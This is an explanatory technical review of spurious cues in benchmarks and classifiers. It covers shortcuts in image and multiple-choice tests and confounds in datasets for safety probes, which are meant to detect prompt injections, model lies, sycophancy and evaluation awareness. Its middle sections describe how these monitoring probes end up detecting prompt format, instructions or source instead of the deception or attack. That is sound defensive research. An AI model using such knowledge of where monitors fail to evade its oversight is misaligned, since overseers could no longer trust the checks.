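VQA-CP tests one kind of cue that its designers knew about. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead worked backwards from a model's errors to find cues. They ran GPT-4o, whose training data outsiders could not inspect, on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possible effects of a spurious cue and named the cue. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In a typical case, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine can mislead a model into answering that it is raining.

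To check that the named cue caused the error, the team used an image generator to make ten images with the cue and ten without it for each question. Both sets had the same right answer, and people checked the images. A question stayed in the benchmark if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 original questions, called anchors, and their 1,240 generated images with the cue.

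The check is an advantage over CounterAnimal, which had no comparable test of the background, but ten images per set is a small sample. A model that gets half of the images right in both sets will show a 30-point drop by chance 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models will do so about 35% of the time if their errors are independent. Since 124 of the 194 candidate cues passed, most of those that passed probably have a real effect, but in that worst case about 37 would have passed by chance. Repeating the check with new images would remove most of these false positives.

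Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Random guessing would average 40.7%, because many questions have few options.

| Model | Anchors | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |

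All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the anchors. Difficulty alone would lower a model's accuracy to chance but not below it, so something leads the models to particular wrong answers. GPT-4o's low score follows from the selection, because the anchors are questions it had already got wrong. Other models may share some of its errors for reasons unrelated to the cue. The ordinary questions are not a close comparison, since they differ from the generated images in subject and style. The cleanest measure of a cue's effect is the difference in accuracy between generated images with and without it, preferably for models that weren't used in the selection.

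Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the anchors from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only about 2 points. Two smaller models gained about 14 points each.

Fine-tuning helped more. The team trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 35.2% on the held-out anchors to 45.6% after training on other anchors, and to 78.4% after training on generated images with the cue. Under the same conditions, Llama 3.2 11B rose from 41.6% to 59.2% and 80.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to ignore a dominant cue and attend to the whole scene.

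VQA-CP suggests a less favorable explanation. Every question in this training set has a cue that points to a wrong answer, so a model can improve by rejecting whichever option the image most obviously suggests. That would also work on new cues, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on those questions did fall, from 73.4% to below 57% for Llama and by 14 points for Qwen. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' normal performance depends on shortcuts, but the drop is consistent with both explanations. The generated images without the cue could help to separate them, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should still do well on those.

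### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice questions can also leak the answer through the options. Suppose the four options are 12, 120, 1,200 and 7. A question writer who started from the right answer, 120, could easily have made 12 and 1,200 by moving the decimal point, so 120 is a good guess even without seeing the question.

Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that language models generally score above chance on multiple-choice questions when they see only the options, according to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026). The models may have memorized the questions during training, or they may infer the missing question from the options, but how they do it is still unclear.

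*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) extends the options-only test to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1. When the models were given only the options, their reasoning was consistent with the answers they chose, but GPT-5 found no obvious cues in it that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the models were given the full question, their reasoning often used the same strategies as it did with only the options. This is some evidence that models use the shortcut during normal testing, which an options-only score can't establish by itself.

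An options-only score changes the baseline. If a model answers 45% of four-option questions correctly when it sees only the options and 60% when it also sees the question, its final score is 35 points above chance, but seeing the question added only 15 points.

The remedy depends on the cause. Questions that first appeared after the model's training would rule out memorization but could still contain telltale wrong options. VQA v2 deals with a similar problem by pairing each question with two images that have different answers. A test writer can apply the same idea to options by writing four questions that share the same four options in the same order, each with a different correct answer. Any strategy that uses only the options then scores exactly 25% on average.

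## Building datasets for safety classifiers

A safety classifier flags text or model behaviour its operator wants to catch, such as a request for help with a weapon, a lie, or a sycophantic reply that agrees with a user's mistake. Training one requires many examples with and without the behaviour, and researchers seldom find both in the same source. They take malicious prompts from collections of attacks, and harmless ones from email archives or ordinary requests. Verified lies by language models are hard to collect, so researchers usually instruct one model to lie and another to be honest, then compare their answers. The two classes then also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour, such as the layout of the source or the wording of the instruction.

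Many of these classifiers are probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. Activations also reflect the language, format and topic of a text, so a probe can use any of these to predict the label.

Most of the studies below score probes by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

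### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets into a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks range from direct requests for harmful content to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Two of the datasets share a setup, so Fomin merges them for the main test. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

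A prompt's source therefore strongly predicts its label. By the published counts, guessing the more common label in each prompt's source dataset would be right 90% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "harmless". The source provides 0.73 bits of information about the label, whose entropy is 1 bit.

A trained classifier can also easily tell from a model's activations which dataset an example came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% with the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and 96.6% with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once and each of which ideally represents one concept.

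Ordinary cross-validation splits every dataset between training and testing, so a probe can score well by recognizing which dataset an example came from. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage by training a probe on all the datasets except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The table shows the AUC of Fomin's probes under both procedures.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
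|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 8.4 points. Results for single datasets varied far more. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the injected instructions arrive in a tool's output, without having trained on any of them. It caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

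Shortcuts are only one possible reason for the gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack that appears nowhere else, which makes the task harder for any classifier. It can also change which label a format predicts in the training data. Accuracy on emails from the Enron archive, which are all harmless, was 99.2% when other Enron emails were in the training data and 82.6% when none were. Without Enron, much of the email left in training comes from attack datasets, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks. Another possible reason is that the pooled AUC compares scores from 17 different probes, which may not share a scale. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

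The test can also be too lenient, because related datasets may share a format. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, the probe's accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. That category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts have similar activations, so training on one had improved the probe's accuracy on the other. Designers should therefore leave out datasets with a common origin together.

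### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin also searched for individual shortcuts among the sparse-autoencoder features. If w is a feature's weight in a probe trained on everything, and w(−i) is its weight without dataset i, its retention is

retention = min over datasets *i* of w(−i) / w

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.05. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. A cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts, and 0.7 gives 28. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

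The next table lists seven methods meant to make a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, and how each changed leave-one-dataset-out performance. Fomin tried the first six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
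| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4 points are in AUC, so they are not directly comparable, but none of the methods helped much. The benchmark's composition is a likely reason the reweighting methods helped so little. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain a single class, and reweighting cannot supply the missing harmless prompts in the style of AdvBench or attacks in the style of Enron.

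Removing the dataset directions lowered accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, though it raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify an attack. This makes the confound harder to remove afterwards than to avoid when collecting the data.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) identifies two kinds of pattern that such probes pick up instead of harmful meaning: the phrasing and format of instructions, and trigger words that often accompany malicious requests. With the Dolly dataset as the harmless class, probes scored 99% to 100% on four malicious datasets, but 18% to 37% on cleaned versions that control for these patterns.

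### When the prompt gives away the lie

A deception probe trained on lies that a model was told to tell can learn to recognize the instruction rather than the lie. To test for this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models answer factual questions twice, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 personas who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly. In this form the data have the usual confound, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt.

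The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so only the answer could reveal the label. The table gives the AUC of six probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeys it. For example, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the candidates are "(13)" and "[11]".

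| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The same kind of orders, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements after one request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
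| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When the test prompts became identical, the fourth and fifth probes, trained on data in which both classes share a prompt, lost almost nothing, while the first two, trained on contrasting orders, fell below chance. The type of probe matters too, since another one trained on nearly the same orders as the first, but fitted differently, fell only to 0.824.

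Sharing a prompt did not remove every unintended signal. The fifth probe had the lowest score on the formatting test: almost every time, it ranked a wrong answer that complied above a right answer that didn't. Truthful answers in ordinary training data usually also comply with what the model is supposed to do, so a probe can learn compliance instead of truth.

For the last probe in the table, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the system prompt orders a wrong answer. They included both the true and the false answer and labelled each by whether it was true, so in these examples giving the true answer always means disobeying the system prompt. After such training, the perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. The 0.976 on the persona data is better evidence because the personas were not used in training. But another result shows that the list of confounds is incomplete.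 On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

A flaw in another dataset gives separate evidence that probes detect the instruction to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models to answer questions falsely, but in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model gave the correct answer. On the 27B model, the probe's AUC was 1.000 for the examples with a lie and 0.998 for those without one. The probe therefore detected the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention that the prompt produced, whether or not the model lied. In a similar control, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the inserted responses made no relevant claim.

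Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's. On the 27B model, the mean AUC fell to 0.485, which Kumar calls a complete collapse. Much of the drop came from the choice of layer, since a probe trained the same way at another layer averaged about 0.92 on the same styles. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUC on the other four from 0.921 to 0.983. The added styles appear in both classes, so they no longer predict the label, but the deceptive prompt still predicts it perfectly.

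The studies also disagree on what a deception probe should detect. *Position* (2026) describes a test of published probes on sarcasm, on a translator's rendering of a deceptive line, and on characters such as an alien or a medieval peasant who say false things because of who they are. It labels all of these as honest and counts any flag as an error. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a contradiction of what the default assistant believes, so by that definition a probe that misses a medieval physician's errors has failed. A designer cannot build a dataset that separates the intended feature from its confounds without first deciding whether that feature is falsehood or intent to deceive.

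### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Some probes are meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. These probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, so a probe can tell the two apart by layout alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format on Llama-3.1-8B by using prompts with four combinations of the two. A language model rewrote user messages as benchmark questions, and the casually formatted evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that a probe flagged as evaluation.

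| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual openings | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first row shows that the usual training data produce a format detector. Rewriting the user messages in academic prose without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe's errors came from layout rather than formal tone.

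Devbunova concludes from the second row that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt once format no longer predicts it. The evidence for this is weaker because all the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, come from one collection of user chats, while all the evaluation prompts come from other datasets. The probe may have learned to recognize those sources. The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because little in the first line of a casual dialogue suggests a test. Training the probe without MuTual and testing it on another source of casual evaluation prompts would help show whether it learned purpose or source.

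Closely matching the two classes keeps them from differing in source, but the choice of wording can still be a confound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style and length. One prompt in each pair mentions a test, and the other reads like an ordinary request. A probe trained on these pairs could still respond to words such as "benchmark". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) wraps identical task texts in several framings and finds that the choice of framing determines whether evaluation awareness seems to rise or fall with model size. Averaging over framings can fix this problem, which remains when results are averaged only over more test questions.

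### Which of two cues a classifier learns

When two cues both predict the label perfectly, the training data don't determine which one a classifier will use, but the outcome follows a regular pattern. In 2026, researchers measured this for 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, formal or casual, and true or false claims.

The experiment had four steps.

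1. **Writing.** For each pair of features, a language model wrote passages with all four combinations of values, on the same topics throughout. A second model checked the labels.
2. **Training.** A classifier saw only two combinations, for example Spanish code as one class and English prose as the other. The researchers used both full fine-tuning of a small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) and a probe on its averaged activations.
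3. **Testing.** The classifier then labelled the two unseen combinations, here Spanish prose and English code. If it put Spanish prose with Spanish code, it had learned the language.
4. **Scoring.** The researchers averaged the log-odds of the classifier's answers over the two unseen combinations to get a margin for one feature over the other.

There were 663 usable pairs, and the researchers ran each in both directions, so that Spanish also went with prose. They then gave every feature one number, its strength s, chosen so that the differences fit the measured margins as well as possible:

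margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work in the same way. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the expected margin would be 5 in favour of language, or odds of about 150 to 1. To check the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

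For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature is enough. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts them by b and prose by −b. The training classes then have the means a + b and −a − b, and a simple probe points along a + b. Its score for Spanish prose is

(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations further, and the squared length of that shift serves as the feature's strength. Language affects every word of a passage, so its shift is large. This description is only approximate for real activations.

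Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. Intensifying the losing feature in a pair, for example by making every sentence of a passage an absurd falsehood, moved the probe's margin by only 0.22 on average and changed its choice in one of 663 pairs. The margins of fine-tuned classifiers moved by about 3.7, enough to reverse their choices in many close pairs.

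Fine-tuned classifiers usually relied more on the intended feature when the prompt named it, for example by asking for a classification by the amount of numerical detail. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. Naming the feature barely affected the probes. If a designer cannot break a correlation in the data, a fine-tuned classifier with an explicit instruction may therefore work better than a probe.

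Counterexamples helped both kinds of classifier, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. But adding only one of the two missing combinations was often not enough. The classifier then handled the combination still missing correctly in 69% of cases, and failed systematically when the strengths differed by more than about 12.7. Most of these failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

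An automated research system ran most of this project's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers rate the project as slightly less rigorous than a progress report from a research training programme, and they worry most about the generated passages. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

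The low rank of lying should also be interpreted narrowly. The classifiers judged passages that another model had written, and a small model may not know which claims are false. A deception probe usually reads a model's activations while that model is lying. The persona results on Llama 3.3 70B suggest that a probe can find a usable signal of truth in a larger model if the training data separate truth from obedience.

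### When an unplanned cue decides the result

Given these strengths, a dataset built to test one confound may really test another. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a sycophancy probe relies on the user's emotional tone. In the training data, every sycophantic reply goes to an emotional user and every honest reply to a calm one. The designer doesn't notice that the sycophantic replies use bullet points and the honest ones use paragraphs, because a different model wrote each set. Suppose also that the strengths are 9 for layout, 4 for tone and 1 for sycophancy, and that the calculation above extends to three features. The test consists of sycophantic replies to calm users, and a positive score counts as correct.

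| Layout of the test replies | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points, as in training | 9 − 4 + 1 = 6 | All correct |
| No layout cue | −4 + 1 = −3 | All wrong |
| Paragraphs | −9 − 4 + 1 = −12 | All wrong |

If the same model writes the test replies, tone pushes every answer the wrong way but layout outweighs it, so the designer sees no errors and wrongly reports that the probe ignores tone. If the test replies come as paragraphs, the designer blames tone for errors that would occur without it, since −9 + 1 is still negative. Only the test without a layout cue measures the effect of tone.

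The safest way to get such a test is to produce both classes with the same model, prompt and formatting, and to vary only the behaviour and the planned confound. If the classes must come from different sources, each source should supply examples of both. Covering every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, because five two-valued cues and two classes make 64 combinations. The strength rankings suggest starting with properties that affect the whole text, such as its language, layout and author, because a probe is most likely to rely on these instead of the behaviour.

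## Testing a finished benchmark before trusting its scores

An unplanned cue is hard to find by looking at individual examples, because each one looks normal and the pattern appears only across the whole dataset. A few small experiments can expose it. In order of increasing effort, a designer can predict the label from the confound's annotation, train models on parts of the image, swap the confound while keeping the object, and compare several training methods.

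The example throughout is an invented dataset with 4,000 training photographs, half of kettles and half of watering cans. In the training set, 90% of the kettles are in kitchens and 90% of the cans are in gardens. The test set has 500 photographs in each group, and a network gets these scores after standard training.

| Group | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kettle in a kitchen | 96% |
| Kettle in a garden | 66% |
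| Can in a garden | 95% |
| Can in a kitchen | 86% |

The designer wants to report that reliance on backgrounds costs the network 30 points on kettles.

### Predicting the label from the annotation

The easiest check is to predict each image's class from its background annotation alone, without using the image. On the training set, this guess is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for always naming the same class, and the mutual information between class and background, I(Y;A), is 0.53 bits. On the test set, the guess is right 50% of the time overall and never in the two minority groups. A model can therefore use the background to do well in training, but the background will mislead it on half of the test set.

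If the training figure had been near 50%, with I(Y;A) near zero, a good score would not have been evidence of robustness. If the test figure had matched what a model can achieve from the objects alone, a good score would not have shown that the network recognizes kettles.

Annotation errors make the problem look smaller. If the background label is wrong for a random 10% of photographs, guessing the object from that label is right for only 82% of the training set, and I(Y;A) appears to be 0.32 bits. Some of the photographs labelled "kettle in a garden" actually show kitchens, and the measured gap shrinks from 30 points to 24.

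A similar check can expose faulty labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers benchmarks in which a model must name the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. On one set of 34 failed runs, a rule that used only a step's position could be right 88% of the time. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures in τ-bench, one of the sources. In the other failures, the label follows a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers scored only the confirmed failures, using position was hardly better than guessing.

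### Training on the background only and on the object only

An annotation can predict the label even if no network can read the confound from the pixels. To find out whether a network can, the designer trains one on photographs with the object hidden and another on objects against plain grey. The table gives invented results on two sets of new photographs, one with the training set's 90% split and one with an even split.

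| What the network sees | 90% split | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Background, with the object's outline visible | 92% | 68% |
| Background, with a whole rectangle hidden | 84% | 50% |
| Object on grey | 91% | 88% |

The 84% score shows that a network can identify the background setting. A score near 50% would have undermined any claim that the background causes the network's errors.

The even split tests whether the masked images leak information about the object. A model that uses only the background, kitchen or garden, scores 50% on it, so the 68% in the first row must come from something else. The likely source is the outline, since a black patch with a spout and a handle is easy to recognize as a kettle. Hiding the whole rectangle around the object removes the excess over 50%.

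The object-only network scores 92% on kettles from kitchens and 78% on kettles from gardens. It never saw a background, so the background can't have caused this 14-point gap, and reliance on the background can't explain the full 30-point drop. Many of the garden kettles are sooty camping kettles. To find out whether these are hard to recognize or just rare in training, the designer can retrain the object-only network on equal numbers of camping kettles and other kettles.

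If the object-only network had scored near 50%, the designer could not have concluded that the standard network relies on the background over the object, because the background would have been its only usable cue.

For text, the equivalent is a model given only one part of the input or only simple features. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) uses logistic regression on single words and pairs of neighbouring words to predict the answers to language-model benchmarks.

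### Silhouettes in published background-only scores

The leak through the outline is large in real data. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained networks on backgrounds with the object masked either along its outline or with a rectangle around it. They used Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, and Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes that usually appear in typical surroundings. They also collected two new test sets for Hard ImageNet, one with unusual backgrounds (such as a volleyball on snow) and one with nearly uniform backgrounds.

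| Test set | Outline visible | Whole rectangle hidden | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 51.3% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Hard ImageNet, original | 95.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 78.9% | 56.6% | 6.7% |
| Hard ImageNet, uniform backgrounds | 67.9% | 24.2% | 6.7% |

The paper's main results table reports 51.3% for the version with the dog's outline visible and labels it "background". A reader who took that label at face value would think a dog's surroundings identify its breed half of the time. The appendix reports 7.8% for the version with the outline hidden, and Janouskova and colleagues conclude from this figure that context matters little for breeds.

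Even the rectangle leaks some information. A network should have almost no clues to the object on the uniform backgrounds, but it scored 24.2%. The rectangle's size, shape and position still hint at the object, and objects that often appear together, such as a snorkel and a diving mask, can remain in view. The scores are also imprecise because this test set has only 99 images.

The outline doesn't always matter this much. Of the background-only datasets that Xiao and colleagues made from ImageNet-9, one kept the object's outline and two hid the whole rectangle around the object, and networks scored in the same range on all three. On a one-to-one version of Spawrious, the network given backgrounds with outlines scored 2.6%, below the 25% expected by chance, so it evidently followed the background and ignored the outline. A designer should therefore report scores with both masks, the one that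 keeps the outline and the one that hides it.

Object-only images can also contain background, since a rectangular crop around the object keeps the scenery in its corners. On a dataset of mushroom species, Janouskova and colleagues' network scored 43.1% on such crops and 39.0% after they also masked the corners. The difference may come partly from removing the scenery and partly from masks that cut into the mushroom.

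### What a failed baseline leaves open

A background-only model that scores at chance does not prove that the dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI. In one, they copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset because each hypothesis appears once with every label, but a model that reads the premise can score 100% by copying the label from it.

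A premise-only baseline would find that flaw, so they built another version on which both baselines fail. It adds one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair determines the label.

| Code word in the premise | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

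Each code word appears equally often with every label, so one word alone carries zero bits about the label, but the two together carry all 1.58 bits. Images can have the same flaw. Suppose that in a balanced dataset, kettles were sharp in kitchens and blurred in gardens, while cans were blurred in kitchens and sharp in gardens. Neither the setting nor the sharpness alone would predict the label, but the combination would.

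The team also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with the full input. They describe the 4.5-point gain as solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one case, the noun "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues treat the whole gain as an artefact because one noun seems useless to a person. Some of the gain may be legitimate, though, because the noun is part of the premise and sometimes bears on the answer.

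Filtering a dataset against weak baselines does not guarantee that it is clean. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, used wrong answers selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a stronger model that read the full input, then solved the test easily.

A successful baseline shows that a cue exists but not that models with the full input use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how researchers tested this for natural language inference by running full-input models on altered examples.

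### Removing or swapping the confound

To measure how much the network relies on the background, the designer cuts the kettles out of the test photographs and pastes each one into a new kitchen and a new garden. The standard network then gets the following scores, which are invented.

| Origin of the kettle | In a new kitchen | In a new garden |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen photographs | 94% | 80% |
| Garden photographs | 79% | 63% |

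The accuracy gap between kitchen kettles in kitchens and garden kettles in gardens is 31 points, about the same as in the original photographs. Changing only the background lowers accuracy by 14 to 16 points, and changing only the kettles lowers it by 15 to 17. The designer can still claim that the network relies on backgrounds, but the effect is about 15 points instead of 30. If changing only the background had not affected accuracy, the designer would have had to drop the claim.

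On Hard ImageNet, the network that Janouskova and colleagues trained on whole photographs scored 97.3% on the original test set and 81.3% on the unusual backgrounds, a drop of 16 points. The network trained on objects with the background fully masked still dropped 10 points, from 95.4% to 85.4%, which suggests that the unusual photographs contain harder objects. On the uniform backgrounds, the whole-photograph network lost 6.8 points and the object-only network lost nothing, so the background probably explains that drop. As with the unusual photographs, removing backgrounds from CounterAnimal left more than half of the gap.

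The replacement background affects the result. A random background often suggests a wrong class, while a blank one suggests none but looks unlike anything in training. *Inference Dynamics* uses random backgrounds for its main analysis of ImageNet-9 and blank ones as a stricter alternative. Xiao and colleagues found that for about 35% of ImageNet-9 images, a standard network classified the original photograph correctly but failed on a random background. This figure probably overstates how often the network needs the original background, because a random background comes from another class eight times out of nine and pasting leaves visible edges.

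The designer should also choose the new backgrounds before looking at the network's answers. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that fooled the network. The most effective single background, an insect background, fooled it on 52% of objects that were not insects. These figures are useful for judging the risk from an attacker, but not much use for estimating how often backgrounds cause errors in ordinary photographs.

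Some recent benchmarks for AI agents apply a similar test before accepting a confound. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies misleading associations in agents' records of past runs. It includes a suspected association only if it disappears both in a statistical test that controls for its supposed cause and in an edited dataset where that cause stays constant. An association that survives the edit must have another cause, so it is excluded. By that standard, the kettle designer would have to describe the camping kettles before publishing, because part of the gap remains when the background stays the same.

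*Auditing Failure Attribution* moves one cue in an agent's log while leaving the agent's error in place. It measures both accuracy and whether the model's answer follows the cue, because a model can depend on a cue without copying it. For example, a garden background might lead a network to mislabel a kettle as a bucket, even though a watering can is the object it associates with gardens.

### Comparing several training methods

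Researchers also use benchmarks to rank training methods, and this requires a separate check. Suppose the designer measures worst-group accuracy for four methods, and kettles in gardens are the worst group for all four. Standard training scores 66%, reweighting 74%, group DRO 76%, and retraining the last layer on balanced data 77%.

With 500 photographs, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the designer can say that the three special methods beat standard training, but not which of them is best. The object-only network recognized 78% of the same kettles, so the special methods may already have removed most of the reliance on backgrounds. If all four methods had scored the same, the designer could not have used the benchmark to claim that any special method helps.

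How researchers choose a method's settings can matter more than which method they use. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, a collection they named SubpopBench. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping based on overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below the best possible choice. Using the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no background labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

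The scoring rule matters too. The same team found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's "kettle" answers that are correct. A method can recognize more garden kettles just by answering "kettle" more often. As a further precaution, *Auditing Failure Attribution* calculates how far the mix of test cases would have to change before two methods swapped ranks.

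### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues used the comparison of methods to audit the benchmarks. They started from a disagreement in the published SubpopBench scores. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of images showing 60 kinds of objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. Across methods, the scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

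Bell and colleagues propose three requirements. The audit covers eight existing benchmarks and 22 methods, although the results also include Coloured MNIST, and *Change is Hard* itself counts 20 methods.

1. **ERM Failure.** Standard training should do worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
2. **Discriminative Power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
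3. **Convergent Validity.** A benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that measure the same thing, and less with others.

The last requirement needs a number for what a benchmark measures. Bell and colleagues use K, which estimates how much of the difficulty comes from the confound:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst test group | images, reweighted model) / P(the same labels | images, standard model) ]

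The reweighted model has the same architecture and training, except that each example's loss is multiplied by N / N(a,y), the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, a landbird on land has a weight of 1.4 and a waterbird on land a weight of 86, so a model that follows the background incurs a much larger loss. A high K means that penalizing reliance on the confound greatly improves performance on the worst group, while a K near zero means it makes little or no difference.

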